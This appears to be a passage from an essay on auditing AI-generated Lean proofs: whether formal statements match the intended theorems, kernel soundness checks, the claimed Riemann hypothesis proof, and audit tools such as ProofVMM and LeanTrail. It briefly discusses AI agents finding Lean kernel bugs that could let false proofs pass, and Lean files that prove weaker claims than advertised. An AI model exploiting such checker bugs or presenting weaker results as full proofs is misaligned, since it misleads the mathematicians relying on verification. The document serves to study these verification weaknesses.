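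Requiring the original code to satisfy the specification has the same weakness as Mistral's method, because it assumes the code is correct. A correct specification of varinteger's decoder, tested at 2⁶⁴ − 1, would fail this check, and the specification would appear to be wrong even though the error is in the decoder.

*claimcheck* (2026), a NeurIPS workshop paper, uses back-translation instead, with a judge that compares the English version of the specification with the original requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the specification, written in the verification language Dafny, removes the last, so 5, 6, 7 becomes 5, 6 rather than 6, 7. The program satisfies the specification, so the verifier accepts it, and only the comparison in English reveals the mistake. The judge also receives a list of rewrites in each language that don't change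 the meaning, such as merging two conditions into one, and a list of mismatches to look for, such as a wrong constant or a missing condition.

Such a comparison needs a requirement, and in Mistral's bug search there often isn't one. For varinteger, the closest thing is the documentation. According to its entry for `signed_decode`, the function should "decode a byte slice into a i64 (signed) integer" and return the number of bytes read. The entry doesn't mention zigzag encoding or specify which integer a given byte slice should produce.

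## Audits of machine-checked mathematics written by AI

In Mistral's bug search, Leanstral had to guess what each program was for. Mathematicians usually have a written claim to compare with the Lean code, but when AI writes both the formal statement and the proof, perhaps nobody has compared them. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) describes a case where the AI system AxiomProver wrote both. It received an open problem in ordinary mathematical language, with a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean, and returned one file with a formal statement and another with a complete proof.

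The argument for trusting such work has three premises:

1. The kernel is sound, so any formal statement whose proof it accepts is true.
2. The kernel really has checked a complete proof of this statement.
3. The formal statement says what the theorem says.

If all three hold, the theorem is true, and nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The proof exists only as Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187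 files.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The statement expresses full confidence in the proof, based on four tests from Xena's November 12 blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Together, the tests cover all three premises.

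The soundness of the kernel had been in some doubt that summer. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding kernel bugs, and links to two postmortems from August. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. Still, a bug would be hard to notice in 17 million lines that nobody has read.

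The communities therefore used several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, and all of them accepted the proof. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts is true in a model built from set theory. This evidence is not fully independent, because Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that consistency proof. But a false proof would also have had to pass the other checkers, such as nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

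Checking a proof of this size takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could say nothing about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the official kernel accepted every file, that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda checked the whole export in 28 minutes. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the Lean files could not have interfered with the checkers.

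Some file could also have changed the meaning of a term in the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with this risk by putting the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, `comparator` and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

### What a reader has to check

What remains is to read Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. With names added for its conditions, it is:

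```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (zero : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (nontrivial : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (not_one : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Because the statement has a proof, the reader can ignore every mistake that would make it false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It compiles, but nobody could prove it. The reader of a proved theorem only has to check whether it is too weak, for instance because its conditions exclude too many zeros or `riemannZeta` is some other function.

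The condition `s ≠ 1` has no effect on the statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns it one, much as Lean does for 1/0. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause guide to the statement, gives this value as about −0.977, which isn't zero, so the condition excludes nothing. An early version left the condition out, and two mathematicians pointed out the danger. Without the condition, an assigned value of 0 would have made the statement false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

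To check `riemannZeta`, one can use theorems about it instead of reading its definition. Mathlib has these two:

```lean
example {s : ℂ} (h : 1 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s :=
  zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow h

example {s : ℂ} (h : s ≠ 1) : DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s :=
  differentiableAt_riemannZeta h
```

The first is that the function equals the usual series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s exceeds 1. The second is that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, so `riemannZeta` is the right function.

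Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Those statements are his own, and they cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes some zeros with real part 0, but the hypothesis was never about those. For example, one L-function is ζ(s) · (1 − 2⁻ˢ), which is zero at s = 2πi / ln 2. In total, people have to read about twenty lines.

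### Why helper lemmas don't need an audit

In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) turn this practice into a general rule. An auditor should read the final statement and every definition it depends on, down to a trusted library such as Mathlib. Lemmas with complete proofs need no audit. In a proof that merge sort meets the earlier specification `SortsLists`, the auditor would read `SortsLists` but none of the lemmas about merging.

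This is because a proved lemma is true in Lean, however strange it looks. Their example is that log(x/x) = 0 for every real x. At x = 0 the expression is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but the lemma holds in Lean, where 0/0 and log 0 are both 0. A proof that uses this lemma is still valid, and if the final statement is faithful, the theorem is true. But a lemma that ends in `sorry` is unproved and may be false, and anything follows from a false lemma, so an auditor has to read those lemmas as well.

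ProofVMM gives each claim two scores from 0 to 4, one for how far Lean has checked the proof and one that also accounts for the audit. Mickus and Petkevičius call the difference between the scores a compile-faithfulness gap, which is separate from the percentage of that name in the translation experiments. They applied ProofVMM to ten projects on a collaborative platform. The goal of each project is to show that a computer can multiply two n-bit numbers in time proportional to n(log n)^(1−κ) for some κ above zero, where a larger κ means a faster method.

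| Projects | κ | Label on the platform | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, based on OpenAI's constructions | 2⁻¹⁸², 2⁻¹⁵⁴ and 2⁻¹²⁹ | proved | full claim |
| 2 | 0.0000367 and 0.0000510 | proved | special cases only |
| 2 | 0.0000640 and 0.000126 | open | faithful target, one lemma missing |
| 3 | 0.0033 to 0.0036 | open | target goes beyond its source |

Five projects are labeled "proved", but only three prove the full claim. The other two prove statements about fixed numbers and finite tables instead of the general result. These two are also the more ambitious, with values of κ more than 10³⁴ times as large. The targets in the last row are unconditional, while the proposals behind them rely on five unproved assumptions. Proving such a target would be a real success, but nothing currently supports it.

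Counting lemmas would have given a very different impression, since 87.9% of all entries in the campaign have proofs. In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 21 theorems for one of the open projects, but none helped to prove the missing parts. Some were about the wrong object because the model had misunderstood what the number 1,152 counted.

A single auditor made these judgements. The auditor relied on the platform's record of which proofs Lean had accepted, so the audit tested the statements but not the proofs.

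### Language models as auditors

In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the reading. Their program, LeanTrail, reports which of a paper's definitions and theorems the Lean code covers. A language model compares the statements in the paper with those in the code, while separate software traces `sorryAx` through the code to find unfinished proofs. The model isn't given the software's findings and can't change a proof's status from unfinished to finished.

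In one example, a theorem gives a bound with a constant c that must be the same in all cases. The Lean version introduces c after the set A and the size N, so c can vary with them. This is the same kind of mistake as the swapped quantifiers in the extreme value theorem, and LeanTrail correctly reported only a partial match.

On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail was right 91.8% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. The 50 items that had no counterpart raised these averages, because both models almost always classified them correctly. The most important verdict is "formalized", which means that the statement matches and the proof is complete. With Gemini, 17.9% of these verdicts were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none were wrong, but only 52.4% of the items that qualified received the verdict, often because the model rejected items for harmless differences such as a rounded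 threshold.

The label was correct for only seven items, so Gemini's 17.9% amounts to one or two mistakes per run. If the pattern holds on larger samples, GPT-6 Sol would be the better filter, since people would need to reread only the statements it rejects. Venturim and colleagues still want a person to confirm every positive verdict before anyone relies on it.

### Lean files that prove something else

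In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems have such code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves more than it does. When Xena's post appeared, nobody had systematically run the four tests on the collection, although the post's author saw no reason to expect failures.

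These mismatches are easy to find by reading the statement, but the first solution of Erdős Problem 124 shows a harder case. On November 30, 2025, word spread that Harmonic's system Aristotle had solved the problem in Lean by itself. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that morning, Nguyễn and Buzzard (2025) discussed whether this was important. Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement.

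The caution was justified. Paul Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in that version of the problem, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Without that hypothesis, the result follows from a known theorem, Brown's criterion. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than the one Erdős meant to pose.

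Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a faulty formalization. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the Google DeepMind collection that the statement came from, confirms that the Lean code had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it. The omission that made the problem easy was in Erdős's own text, so comparing the Lean with the English would not have revealed it.

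Sometimes the English statement of a problem is ambiguous. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first Lean proof settled one reading of a vague problem, but nobody was sure that reading was the intended one. On January 6, 2026, Aristotle proved the version that resolved the problem.

Such cases are a minority in *Formal Conjectures*. Of the 291 faulty statements that contributors have fixed, at least 83% were errors in translating accurate, clear English. The paper also tests Leanstral 1.5 on 100 statements from the collection. With tools, it proved 38, compared with 68 for Claude Opus 5. A later audit found at least 14 of the 100 statements unfaithful. Seven of these were about as hard as the originals or harder, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how well the models prove statements, but each proof still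 needs a check that its formal statement matches the original.

### When the Lean proof is right and the paper may not be

noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize problems, on September 8, 2026. The result shows that solutions of the equations of motion for a fluid under an external force can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof. The formal statement is strong evidence because it was already in *Formal Conjectures* and OpenAI changed only things like notation and imports.

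Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof differs from the written one and so can't show that the written one is correct. For example, the written proof solves an equation with a given function F on the right-hand side. It claims to control m derivatives of the solution by using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the Lean version needs m + 5. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen don't dispute that the theorem is true.

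The difference comes from summing a series over two-dimensional frequencies. Solving the equation uses up one derivative, and the series converges if its terms shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. The paper uses the inverse cube, for a total of four derivatives, and the Lean code uses the inverse fourth power, for a total of five. The inverse cube is enough, so the paper's estimate appears to be correct, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different method.

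A simpler example shows how this can hide a real mistake. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong (at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1). They asked for that argument in Lean and received a correct proof with the right factors, much like this one:

```lean
theorem poly_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
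    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored :
      x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the written proof is still wrong.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) is based on a proof draft by ChatGPT, which Aristotle turned into Lean. The human authors noticed only afterwards that the draft had a gap, because one of its functions did not always send different inputs to different outputs, as the proof required. This confused them, since the formal proof was already complete. After translating the Lean back into ordinary language, they discovered that Aristotle had found a function that worked, and they used it in the published paper. If they had trusted the Lean check and published the draft, the paper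 would have contained a wrong proof of a true theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This worst-case result doesn't establish how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

Readers who only want to know that the Navier–Stokes theorem is true can ignore the paper, but if they want to use one of its estimates in other work, that estimate needs the same audit as a final theorem. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no paper, but mathematicians therefore have little to learn from. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent reading project, is reconstructing the argument from the code.

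### How much people have to read

Reading one statement is far less work than refereeing a proof, and this is the best reply to these worries. A referee has to follow every step, and a single gap can ruin the result. The work of reading a statement doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Many people can read it independently, and they can do so before a proof exists, when nobody is tempted to adjust the statement to fit. One reading also covers every later attempt at a proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, works this way. Epoch took 50 statements from the DeepMind collection and autoformalized the rest. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed each autoformalized statement. After that, `comparator` can check any model's proof without further help from an expert.

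The reply is convincing for the Riemann hypothesis because the reader has to check only about twenty of the 17 million lines, and the definitions behind those lines come from a library that many experts have used and reviewed.

The assurance from a machine-checked proof is much weaker when the statement needs many new definitions. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that theorem says, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Xena describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, and reports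 no encounter with anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

A proof of the classification shows that no group is missing from the list, but it would not reveal a definition so broad that the list includes groups that don't belong on it.

Reading 5,600 lines is less work than reading the whole proof, and small test theorems can help, as the two about `riemannZeta` did. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind. But someone still has to judge whether the tests are strong enough to rule out a wrong definition, like the earlier `twice` that always returned 0.

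In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics with AI, but expect lasting damage if it is done badly.
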